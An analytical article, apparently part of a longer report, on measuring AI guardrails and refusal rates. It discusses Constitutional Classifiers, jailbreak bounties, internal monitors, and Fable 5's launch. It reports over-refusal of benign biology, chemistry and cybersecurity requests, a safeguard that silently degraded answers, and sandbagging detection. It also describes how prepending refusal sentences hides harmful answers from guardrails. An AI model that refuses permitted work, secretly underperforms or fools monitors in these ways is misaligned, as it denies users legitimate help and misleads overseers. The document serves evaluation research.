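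Counting refusals by source also doesn't show how many refusals a guardrail adds. Suppose a model alone would refuse 270 of 300 harmful requests. The provider adds a guardrail that stops 200 requests before they reach the model, 190 of which the model would have refused anyway. The log will list 200 refusals by the guardrail and 80 by the model, but the guardrail has raised the total by only 10, from 270 to 280. To measure this difference, testers have to run the same requests with the guardrail switched off, which usually requires the provider's help.

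### How averaging rewards refusal

A research team that included people from the UK AI Security Institute studied what safety benchmarks measure when used together. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian news report, the team analysed eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions and results from up to 192 systems. It used methods from psychometrics, the field behind aptitude and IQ tests.

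The benchmark results reflected three largely separate qualities: how readily a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how well it handles requests whose danger depends on context. A model that refuses often isn't necessarily more truthful. Averaging several tests that all reward refusal counts the same tendency more than once, so a model can raise its overall score by refusing indiscriminately.

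Suppose a safety score averages three tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and one test of whether it answers harmless ones. A developer makes the model more cautious, so that it refuses 5 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 12 points more of the harmless ones. The average rises by 0.75 points. If the score used one test of each kind, the same change in behaviour would lower it by 3.5 points.

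A high score can come from indiscriminate refusal, but a model that has become better at recognising danger will also do well on all three refusal tests. Evaluators can tell the two apart by checking the model's results on harmless requests, such as the hard subset of OR-Bench, before averaging any scores.

### Questions that separate the models

According to Assodigitale, fewer than 2% of the questions in the eight benchmarks really distinguished between models. Most were too easy or too hard for nearly all the models.

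The Rasch model, a standard tool in psychometrics, shows why such questions are uninformative. It gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty *z*, and sets the probability of a correct response to

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*)).

A question provides *p*(1 − *p*) information about a system's ability, θ, where *p* is the system's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so one question of the first kind is as useful for estimating ability as about 25 of the second. The Stanford page on XSTest fits this model to 36,450 responses. On responses not used for fitting, the model ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time.

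The study of eight benchmarks used this idea to shorten the tests. Three tests of 25 well-chosen questions measured the three qualities better than random samples of the same size. For the refusal benchmarks HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, about ten questions gave nearly the same result as the full test when each question was chosen based on the previous answers. The estimated saving was 97% to 99% of the cost.

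The same methods may help to catch sandbagging, which here means that a model recognises a test and behaves more cautiously than usual. The team looked for odd patterns, such as passing the hardest questions but failing easy ones. This detected 80–100% of models instructed to be overly cautious, but also flagged about one in ten models that were not sandbagging. Comparing a model with its own earlier results raised detection to 94–97%. The sandbagging models were only following instructions, so a model that had learned to hide its behaviour could be harder to catch.

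Short tests are useful for ranking models, but measuring a guardrail's error rates requires a large test. A guardrail that makes no mistakes on ten independent questions could still have an error rate of about 26%. Short tests compensate for having few questions by relying on the assumption that questions that were hard for earlier systems will also be hard for a new one. That assumption fails for a guardrail with an unusual weakness. LlamaGuard 4 caught more than half of the violations in messaging posts but only 3% of those under the GDPR, and a ten-question test might not include any privacy questions.

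## What experiments on a single guardrail have found

Two guardrails may score differently because of their training data, size or policies, or because of the tester's settings. An experiment on one guardrail can narrow down the cause by changing a single thing, such as whether the guardrail is on, while keeping the requests and the main model the same.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and the two best-known results come from different versions. For the first, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks, no submitted method got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model gives.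 But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is far too much for a product.

The other result, a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points, comes from a later system that covers only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested that system with automated attacks. Quoting the thousands of hours alongside the 0.38 points combines one guardrail's resistance to attack with another's false refusals.

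The later system's request and answer classifiers each needed a threshold. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, at most 0.5 points more than the model without classifiers
- on WildChat conversations with a single turn, at most 5% in total
- on OR-Bench, at most 5 points more than the model without classifiers

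The block rates mentioned earlier, 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) alone and 95% with the classifiers, came from 5,681 held-out attacks. An attack counted as successful only if the answer wasn't a refusal, covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answers, and passed a final check by a language model. Some attacks counted as blocked may therefore have received a poor answer instead of a refusal.

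Blocking an answer partway through can also be too late. In a separate check on 10,000 answers to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of those cases the text a user would have seen before the cut-off was already harmful. Counting those as misses lowers the rate to about 95.5%.

### Whether the thresholds had seen the attacks

The researchers call the 5,681 attacks held out because they use techniques that are absent from the classifiers' training data. But these attacks are a subset of a larger set, and the researchers chose the thresholds to maximise detection on "our jailbreaking dataset". They don't say that they excluded the subset when choosing the thresholds, so the thresholds may have been fitted partly to the attacks behind the 95% figure.

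If so, the figure isn't held out in the sense used for guardrail benchmarks and is probably slightly too high. Two thresholds can't be fitted to thousands of individual attacks, so choosing them this way could explain only a small part of the 81-point gap between the guarded and unguarded models. If the 5,681 attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points, and picking the combination of thresholds that happened to score best would probably raise the figure by about that much.

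However, all the attacks are attempts to get answers to the same ten questions. If the results for attacks on the same question had a correlation of just 0.05, the whole set would be as informative as about 190 independent attacks, and the margin of error would be about 3 points. The balance between the two thresholds could also suit these techniques better than new ones. The researchers could have avoided this second problem with little extra work by choosing the thresholds on the other attacks and then running the held-out ones once.

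The figure for ordinary users is less likely to be biased, because the researchers set the limits on WildChat and OR-Bench but measured the rise in refusals on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If the guardrail added 19 refusals and removed none, the 95% interval is about 0.24 to 0.59 points.

### False refusals in chemistry

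A guardrail against chemical weapons is most likely to wrongly flag harmless chemistry, which is a small part of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured false positives on chemistry separately. They used questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, along with 1,000 chemistry conversations that a language model found in WildChat.

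| Test set | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | Rise in refusals | 0.38 points |
| MMLU chemistry | False positives | 1.50% |
| WildChat chemistry | Classifier blocks where the model had not refused | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry | False positives | 26.05% |

If someone sent ten unrelated requests, the chance of at least one being wrongly stopped would be 95% at the GPQA rate and about 4% at the rate for ordinary conversations.

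Exam questions aren't typical requests, so the guardrail might refuse fewer than a quarter of working chemists' requests. The WildChat figure comes from real users, but few of them are likely to ask graduate-level questions, and the researchers had also used WildChat to set the thresholds. The true rate for a professional chemist is probably in the wide range between the two figures.

Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers didn't understand advanced chemistry well enough. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on these questions when robustness was held at 20%, which supports that explanation. But this result may not hold for a system that blocks 95% of attacks.

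Chemistry probably doesn't account for all of the extra refusals on Claude.ai. At a block rate of 3.4%, chemistry would have to make up about 11% of all conversations to explain them. Another likely source is the policy itself, which requires the request classifier to flag any conversation in which a user tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. If a user invents a code for a children's treasure hunt, stopping the conversation is correct under that policy but is a false refusal from the user's point of view.

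The researchers trained the classifiers on examples generated from a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. Including the harmless list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. A classifier that can tell ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a lower threshold, and so catch more attacks, without exceeding the limits on false positives.

### The four designs of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design, with its separate request and answer classifiers, and compared it with three successors. The first two were the exchange classifier and the pair of small and large classifiers described earlier. The third replaced the small classifier with a probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

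The main measure of robustness is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that paid attackers found per query. A vulnerability is high-risk if one method gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, and each of those answers scores at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated assuming that each discovery is an independent random event.

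| Design | Model it guarded | Production refusals | Vulnerabilities found | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 19 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 9 (1 to 32) |
| Small, then large classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 9 (3 to 21) |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 (0.1 to 28) |

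The last design has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on only one discovered vulnerability. If the design were as vulnerable as the first, a result at least this favourable would happen about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance would produce an advantage that large over the first design about 4.5% of the time. These results are reasonable evidence that reading the request and answer together helps, but weak evidence about which of the three newer designs is best.

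Queries are also an awkward unit of measurement, because an attacker may send thousands while refining one method. For the last two designs, Anthropic stopped charging attackers' queries against a fixed credit, gave attackers sample questions with grading rubrics, and replaced four of the eight target questions. Free queries could lower the vulnerability rate by encouraging attackers to send more, while sample questions could raise it by making attackers more effective.

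The count also leaves out some successful attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks (methods that work on most questions in a field) for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Those attacks matter at least as much as the five in the table to a company deciding whether the design is safe enough.

The production refusal rates are not quite comparable either. A chart in the paper labels all four as rates from the first week after deployment, but according to the text, the last one comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a guardrail scores real traffic without acting on it. At these rates, the last design would refuse about 500 queries in a million, more than the 360 to 380 for the two designs before it. Its main advantage is that it uses 3.5% of the computing power that the first design's classifiers used.

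### Comparing the two papers

Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate, about 32% lower than that of their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The fall looks larger, at 87%, when they contrast their rate with the 0.38% from 2025.

Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from differences between the two papers' tests and settings.

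| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals counted | Rise above the model's own refusals | All queries the guardrail flagged |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | Queries in production |
| Topic | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Limit when setting thresholds | Up to 0.5 points on longer WildChat conversations, with looser limits elsewhere | 0.1% of WildChat for the first three designs |
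| Test of robustness | Share of automated attacks blocked | Vulnerabilities found by people per query |

The stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference in refusals. The different ways of counting can't explain it, because they make the difference look smaller. The 2026 rate includes queries that the model would have refused anyway, so the guardrail itself could have added even less than 0.05%.

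The 95% from 2025 can't be converted into vulnerabilities per query, so the papers don't show how much more robust the newest design is than the system in the 2025 automated tests. The rebuilt design is the only fair baseline for the newest one.

The 2026 paper also gives no new figure for advanced chemistry. It reports that a probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, but not how many more. In the last design, the probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final score. So, as in 2025, the refusal rate in production could be low even if scientists get many false refusals.

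The attacks in the 2026 paper were held out more carefully in one respect. The probe experiments used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never entered the training data, so a classifier could not benefit from having already seen the same person's favourite tricks. The researchers used the test set to choose the best weights for combining classifiers, but equal weights did nearly as well for the combinations with a probe, so this probably made little difference.

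### Separating the guardrail's refusals from the model's

If a guarded system refuses 95% of attacks, some of those refusals would have happened without the guardrail. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, count the guardrail's refusals separately from the model's. When their guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request. A program can count those sentences exactly, and a judge counts the model's refusals among the remaining answers. The guardrail's share is its blocks divided by all the refusals.

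In one experiment, WildGuard ran in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, with 100 harmful requests in each run. The experiment varied only what the guardrail could read.

| What WildGuard could read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful request | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request that an attacker would send | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
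| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% result can't occur in real use, because the guardrail would never receive the plain request. It can occur in a test if the software stores both versions of the request and passes the plain one to the guardrail by mistake. The researchers found code elsewhere that would make this mistake easy, but they didn't find any other team's published result that it had inflated.

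The researchers chose this analysis after collecting the first data, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. They therefore registered two predictions before testing them on 20 new combinations, and both held.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models without the guardrail to measure how much harm it prevented. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

| Model and type of disguise | No guardrail | WildGuard reads the disguised request | WildGuard reads the plain request |
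|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, first type | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| InternVL3-8B, second type | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, first type | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| Pixtral-12B, second type | 51% | 31% | 1% |

In the realistic setting, WildGuard blocked 116 requests across the four runs, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 59, so about half of the blocked requests would not have produced a harmful answer anyway. This estimate is rough because the models don't always answer the same way twice, and only three of the four reductions were statistically significant.

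The two judges in this experiment also put some responses in both categories. In the first run with the disguised request, they counted 62 refusals and 48 harmful answers from 100 requests, so at least 10 responses counted as both. The count of WildGuard's blocks doesn't have this problem because it needs no judge.

Testing a guardrail with a different model can reveal that it blocks nothing. In one test, the harmful requests were in a part of the input that text-only guardrails don't receive. InternVL3-8B refused 91 of 100 requests with a text-only guardrail and all 100 with a guardrail that read the whole input. The text-only guardrail had blocked none of them, so the model itself made all 91 refusals, while the other guardrail had blocked 99. Pixtral-12B answers such requests more readily, and with no guardrail it gave harmful answers to 60% of them. Adding either of two text-only guardrails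 left that rate almost unchanged, at 59% and 61%, while the guardrail that read the whole input reduced it to 2%.

### Benign controls and overlapping refusals

A guardrail that blocks none of 100 harmful requests might be misclassifying them or might not be receiving them. Zhang and colleagues distinguished these explanations by sending benign requests through the same part of the input. WildGuard and LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked none of the 100 harmful requests, 100 difficult benign requests or 100 ordinary benign requests. Their 100% benign-allow rate therefore didn't show that they could tell benign requests from harmful ones.

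When the requests were in ordinary text, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful ones and LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked 81. The published differences between harmful and benign block rates imply that WildGuard also blocked about 78% of the difficult benign requests and 13% of the ordinary ones, while LlamaGuard-3-8B blocked about 10% and 1%. The researchers don't claim that these rates hold elsewhere. In another of their tests, on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of comparable benign requests.

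The order of counting also affects whether a refusal counts as the model's or the guardrail's. Zhang and colleagues count the guardrail's blocks first, so requests that both would refuse count as the guardrail's. Sharma and colleagues counted the model's refusals first in their WildChat chemistry conversations. The model refused 3.6% of them, including any the classifiers would also have blocked, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%.

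The order of counting can greatly change the share of refusals credited to the guardrail. In the earlier example, a guardrail stops 200 harmful requests, 190 of which the model would have refused anyway, and the system makes 280 refusals in total. The guardrail gets credit for 71% of the refusals if it is counted first, but only 4% if the model is counted first. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by running the guardrail and the model separately on the same requests and publishing how many requests both refused, only the guardrail refused, only the model refused, and neither refused.

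Adding one defence at a time also shows what each contributes. Sharma and colleagues did this on a random tenth of the prompts that people had used to attack the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding a request classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%. The safety training looks weak here partly because the attackers had often reworded their questions to seem harmless. The order matters in this method too, since each defence is credited only with stopping attacks that the earlier ones missed.

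### Monitors that repeat the model's decision

Guardrails and models often refuse the same requests because both react to openly harmful wording. A monitor that reads the main model's internal activity might also overlap with the model because it is only detecting that the model is about to refuse. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer would then also lower the monitor's score, so the monitor would be least useful when the model fails to refuse.

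Mishra and colleagues tested 38 monitors on 15 open models. Some monitors read the model's activity at the end of the user's request, and others just before the reply. The test prompts were reworded versions of harmful and benign requests, some with persuasive framing.

As described earlier, the monitors that read the activity just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. The gain can be split into two parts. If the refusals catch a share *r* of harmful prompts, and the monitor flags a share *h*₁ of the harmful prompts that the model refused and *h*₂ of those it answered, then

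gain = (1 − *r*) × *h*₂ − *r* × (1 − *h*₁).

The first part is what the monitor adds, and the second is what it loses by missing prompts that the model refused. A gain of 12 points would mean that the monitor flagged about 18% of the harmful prompts that the model answered if it missed none of the refused prompts, or about 22% if it missed a tenth of them.

The whole gain therefore comes from prompts the researchers had labelled as answered. Some were refusals that their search for set phrases had missed, and others were hedged or partial answers. A better refusal judge would have raised the 32% and reduced the gain.

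The researchers used several controls to help find out what the monitors were detecting. They compared refused and answered prompts with the same harm label, so that a monitor couldn't appear to follow the model's refusals just by recognising harmful prompts. They also took into account how many of the other 14 models refused each prompt, because some prompts are easier for any model to recognise.

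Their main control uses disagreements between two models, A and B. Among the prompts that one refused and the other answered, let π_A be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered. Let π_B be the same probability for B. The statistic is

π_A + π_B − 1.

The statistic is zero if the two monitors give the same score as each other on every prompt. Model A refuses the prompts that model B answers, and vice versa, so a score that ranks A's refusals higher must rank B's lower. The statistic is positive if each monitor follows its own model's decisions. Scoring prompts by each model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave values of 0.45 to 0.49, a useful reference for a score that only follows the model.

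Monitors that read the model's activity at the end of the request were largely independent of its decision to refuse, but they were poor detectors. The original version of Latent Guard, a published monitor of this kind, ranked harmful prompts less well than a simple classifier based on word frequencies in every model. Better monitors at the same point only matched text classifiers trained on the same examples without using the model's activity. Monitors that read the activity just before the reply detected more, but their outputs tracked the model's decision to refuse. Across the 38 monitors, those more closely linked to the model's decision tended to have larger gains over its refusals.

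This makes the case for internal monitors weaker than it looks from the 44%, at least for these designs. A company could use such a monitor to catch hesitant answers that should have been refusals, but shouldn't rely on it as an independent check when the model is fully willing to help. The test for independence also has a gap, because if all the models plan to refuse for the same reasons, a monitor could detect that shared plan and still have a statistic of zero.

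### Refusal wording that hides a harmful answer

Refusal wording can mislead guardrails as well as searches for set phrases. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that some guardrails treat a refusal sentence as a sign that the whole answer is safe. The training data makes this easy to learn. WildGuard's training set has 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful". In the training set for GuardReasoner, another family of guardrails, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful".

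The researchers added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers from WildGuard's test set, leaving the prompt and the rest of the answer unchanged. They tried three refusal sentences and counted an answer if at least one changed the guardrail's verdict from harmful to harmless. To check whether any added sentence would do the same, they repeated the test with three sentences that weren't refusals, such as a statement about the capital of France.

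| Guardrail | Verdicts changed by a refusal sentence | Verdicts changed by a control sentence |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

These percentages are shares of all harmful answers, including those the guardrail had already missed. WildGuard caught 67% of the unmodified answers. A refusal sentence could lower that to about 30%, hiding more than half of the answers WildGuard would otherwise have caught.

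The control sentences are good evidence that refusal wording causes the change, but the evidence that training data causes the weakness is less direct. The two Nemotron guardrails, which were barely affected, learned from data with a wider range of safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help. But they also differ from the others in their base models and training methods. A cleaner experiment would train separate copies of the same model on each kind of data.

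In the three families that Feng and colleagues tested at two sizes, the smaller guardrail was 6 to 7 points more vulnerable on average. This is a concern for companies that choose a small guardrail to save money.

An ordinary test set can easily miss this weakness, because a guardrail that relies on refusal wording will usually be right if nearly all the refusals in the set are harmless. To detect it, testers need some harmful answers that contain a refusal, and control versions that contain a neutral sentence instead. Any guardrail used as a judge is worth checking the same way, since one with this weakness would count some harmful answers as safe.

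Feng and colleagues reduced guardrails' dependence on refusal wording without retraining, by suppressing a small set of components inside each one. Across seven guardrails, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. F1 for recognising real refusals changed by no more than 2.1 points, so the guardrails could still recognise refusals after most of this dependence was removed.

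## What guardrails in public use have shown

Researchers running an experiment know which requests are dangerous, but a company running a guardrail in a product can see only which requests the guardrail stops. Nobody has labelled the millions it allows, so most evidence from public use is about false refusals. The guardrail on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 is a good example because Anthropic published several figures about it and users complained in public.

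### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but it has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice.

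On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had tuned these classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It said most biology and chemistry requests would fall back for now. In August, Anthropic said it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model.

Users soon found harmless requests that set off the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" did so the day after launch, although it soon got a normal answer. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz had the same trouble with standard cancer terminology. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics. These reports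 show that the guardrail made such mistakes but not how often, since people rarely post about questions that got a normal answer.

When a request seemed aimed at developing advanced language models, one safeguard made Fable 5 give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic switched these cases to ordinary, visible fallbacks, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Outsiders can't count the false refusals of a hidden safeguard, because a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the guardrail or the model is responsible.

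### How 5% of sessions can include almost every biology question

Anthropic's two descriptions of the launch, under 5% of sessions and almost all biology queries, are compatible because they have different denominators.

Suppose users have 10,000 sessions of 20 requests each, and 4,000 of the 200,000 requests are about biology. A guardrail stops 95% of the biology requests and nothing else. The biology requests occur in 400 sessions if people make ten per session, and in 4,000 if they make one per session.

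| | Ten biology requests in a session | One biology request in a session |
|---|---|---|
| Biology requests stopped | 95% | 95% |
| All requests stopped | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Sessions with a fallback | 4% | 38% |

The session rate differs almost tenfold, although the guardrail and the number of biology requests are the same. A session with ten fallbacks also counts the same as a session with one.

An average over sessions doesn't show which users get fallbacks. If every session had an independent 5% chance of a fallback, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one. In practice, a novelist might never see one while a biology teacher sees one every day.

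*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that two outside testers got very different figures for the same filter. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index of ten tests, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The first figure is more relevant to a buyer who wants the model for office work, and the second is more relevant to a hospital.

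The 5% includes sessions where the fallback was correct, so it is not a false-positive rate, although a security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US called it one. If nearly all sessions are harmless, 5% is roughly the upper limit on the share of harmless sessions with a wrong fallback. That limit applies to users as a whole, and the rate in a particular profession could be higher. The figure could therefore be right even though the same practitioner saw many more false alarms in their team's tests, often from terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a publicly known software flaw.

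The 5% also can't be compared with the 0.05% of production queries that Anthropic's newest Constitutional Classifiers flagged, because the 0.05% is a rate per query and covers a different set of topics.

### The argument over the safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes Anthropic's fullest case for strict classifier settings. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls the range they fall in the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

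The margin catches more dangerous requests and should also limit the damage from jailbreaks. Most jailbreaks are narrow, so an attacker who gets slightly past a guardrail with a wide margin reaches only behaviour that was probably harmless.

Anthropic argues that biology makes it hard to draw the line any other way. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present dangerous work as this kind of research, and Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help. The company also compares the strict launch with delaying the model for everyone by weeks or months, since an accurate classifier didn't yet exist.

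The margin was first tested publicly within days, when researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code.

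If those tests are right, the bypass reached only the margin, as expected from Anthropic's argument. But it still led to a suspension of more than two weeks. A miss can therefore seriously harm a company even if it does little harm to the public, which gives the company another reason to accept false refusals.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had trained the classifier to stop that technique, so the rate is weak evidence of how well it would block techniques that nobody has reported. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

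Critics reply that guardrails hurt people doing legitimate work the most. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. CSO suggests that, if Lee's experience is typical, the classifiers may be detecting cybersecurity as a topic instead of distinguishing harmful work from harmless work. Anthropic's stated policy for biology at launch was close to this.

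Anthropic responds that a reply from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. That is true of a single question, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. A long task can also fail completely after one intervention. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Fable 5 scored zero on every task where its safeguards intervened.

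Much of this dispute is about how many false refusals are acceptable to prevent one miss, and neither side gives a number. But a critic could accept Anthropic's view of the stakes and still object to blocking "What is protein?". The chance that this question leads to a weapon is so small that blocking it would make sense only if preventing one miss justified an enormous number of false refusals. The better defence of the mistake is that Anthropic didn't yet have a classifier that could distinguish such questions from dangerous ones.

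### What the 85% reduction leaves out

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's rules in more detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The change mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5.

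If 95% of biology requests had fallen back at launch, an 85% reduction in fallbacks would leave about 14% of requests falling back, assuming people kept asking the same mix of questions. The share could be much higher for a professional biologist.

Anthropic also said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gave no intercept rate, so readers could not tell how much of that content the classifier still caught. Suppose 1,000 biology requests fell back before the update, 40 of them high-stakes, and 150 fell back afterwards. If those 150 include all 40 high-stakes requests, the classifier has become much better at telling requests apart. But they might include only 10, in which case it now misses three quarters of the high-stakes requests it used to catch.

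The retraining makes a real improvement plausible, since Anthropic did more than raise a threshold. But "generally" could mean an intercept rate of 99% or 80%, and the difference matters a great deal for biological weapons. Publishing the rate for each topic might show attackers which topics are least protected. A single overall rate on a held-out set would reveal much less and still let outsiders judge the update.

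In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same update differently, giving the 85% as a reduction in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is a false-refusal figure for easy questions, whereas the August figure was for all biology-related fallbacks. If a fifth of the original fallbacks had been research requests that still fall back, an 85% cut in the rest would reduce the total by only 68%. The two descriptions are consistent if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions, or if fallbacks on research requests fell by a similar share.

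### Fable 5.1 and the 60% reduction

Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September with new cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic claimed they "block 60% fewer false positives than before". In the same announcement, it said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct ones, so the two figures measure different things unless almost every earlier intervention was a mistake.

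Part of the reduction in interventions comes from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards often blocked. If, for example, 40 of every 100 earlier interventions were for such searches, allowing them would remove those 40 without making the classifier more accurate. The classifier would then have to avoid only 20 of the other 60 to reach a 60% reduction.

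The meaning of a 60% cut also depends on the baseline. If the classifier added in July had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut from that level would leave them only 40% below the level at launch.

Whether a block counts as a false positive also depends on the policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and intends to block the first two. Debugging, incident response and the study of captured malware are benign, so blocking them is a mistake. Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in this group but admits that it still blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. A user would call many of those blocks false positives, but a company that counts only unintended blocks would leave them out.

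Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports both how well its cybersecurity classifiers caught harmful requests and how often they blocked harmless ones. The classifiers "fully saturate" a set of harmful examples, meaning they caught essentially all of them. To measure false refusals, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did.

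Using older models' traffic was sensible because people who have had several fallbacks from Fable 5 may stop asking it about security, so its own traffic would contain too few of the requests it handles badly. The labels still depend on the language model that chose the defensive sessions. A perfect score on the harmful examples also can't show how the guardrail handles harder ones.

Another test in the card used vulnerability-finding traffic that Anthropic had collected with its monitoring probes, so the sample excluded any dangerous session the probes did not detect. If the guardrail tends to miss the same sessions, the test will overstate how well the guardrail works.

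Outside attackers provide a more demanding check. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. By the rule of three, this attacker's true success rate on similar harmful queries could still be as high as about 3%.

The card also reports that, on Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of benign requests on sensitive topics and gave harmless responses to 99.53% of harmful ones. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the figures measure the model and its system prompt, not the classifiers that users were complaining about.

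Without a system prompt, the model refused none of the benign requests and gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful ones. Adding the prompt raised the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests by almost five percentage points and the refusal rate on benign requests by about a third of a point.

### Refusals in a cyber defence competition

Complaints about Fable 5 come without a total number of requests, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) provides a total for an earlier period, with 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States. Student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers and asked language models for help. The table shows how often the models refused outright.

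| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
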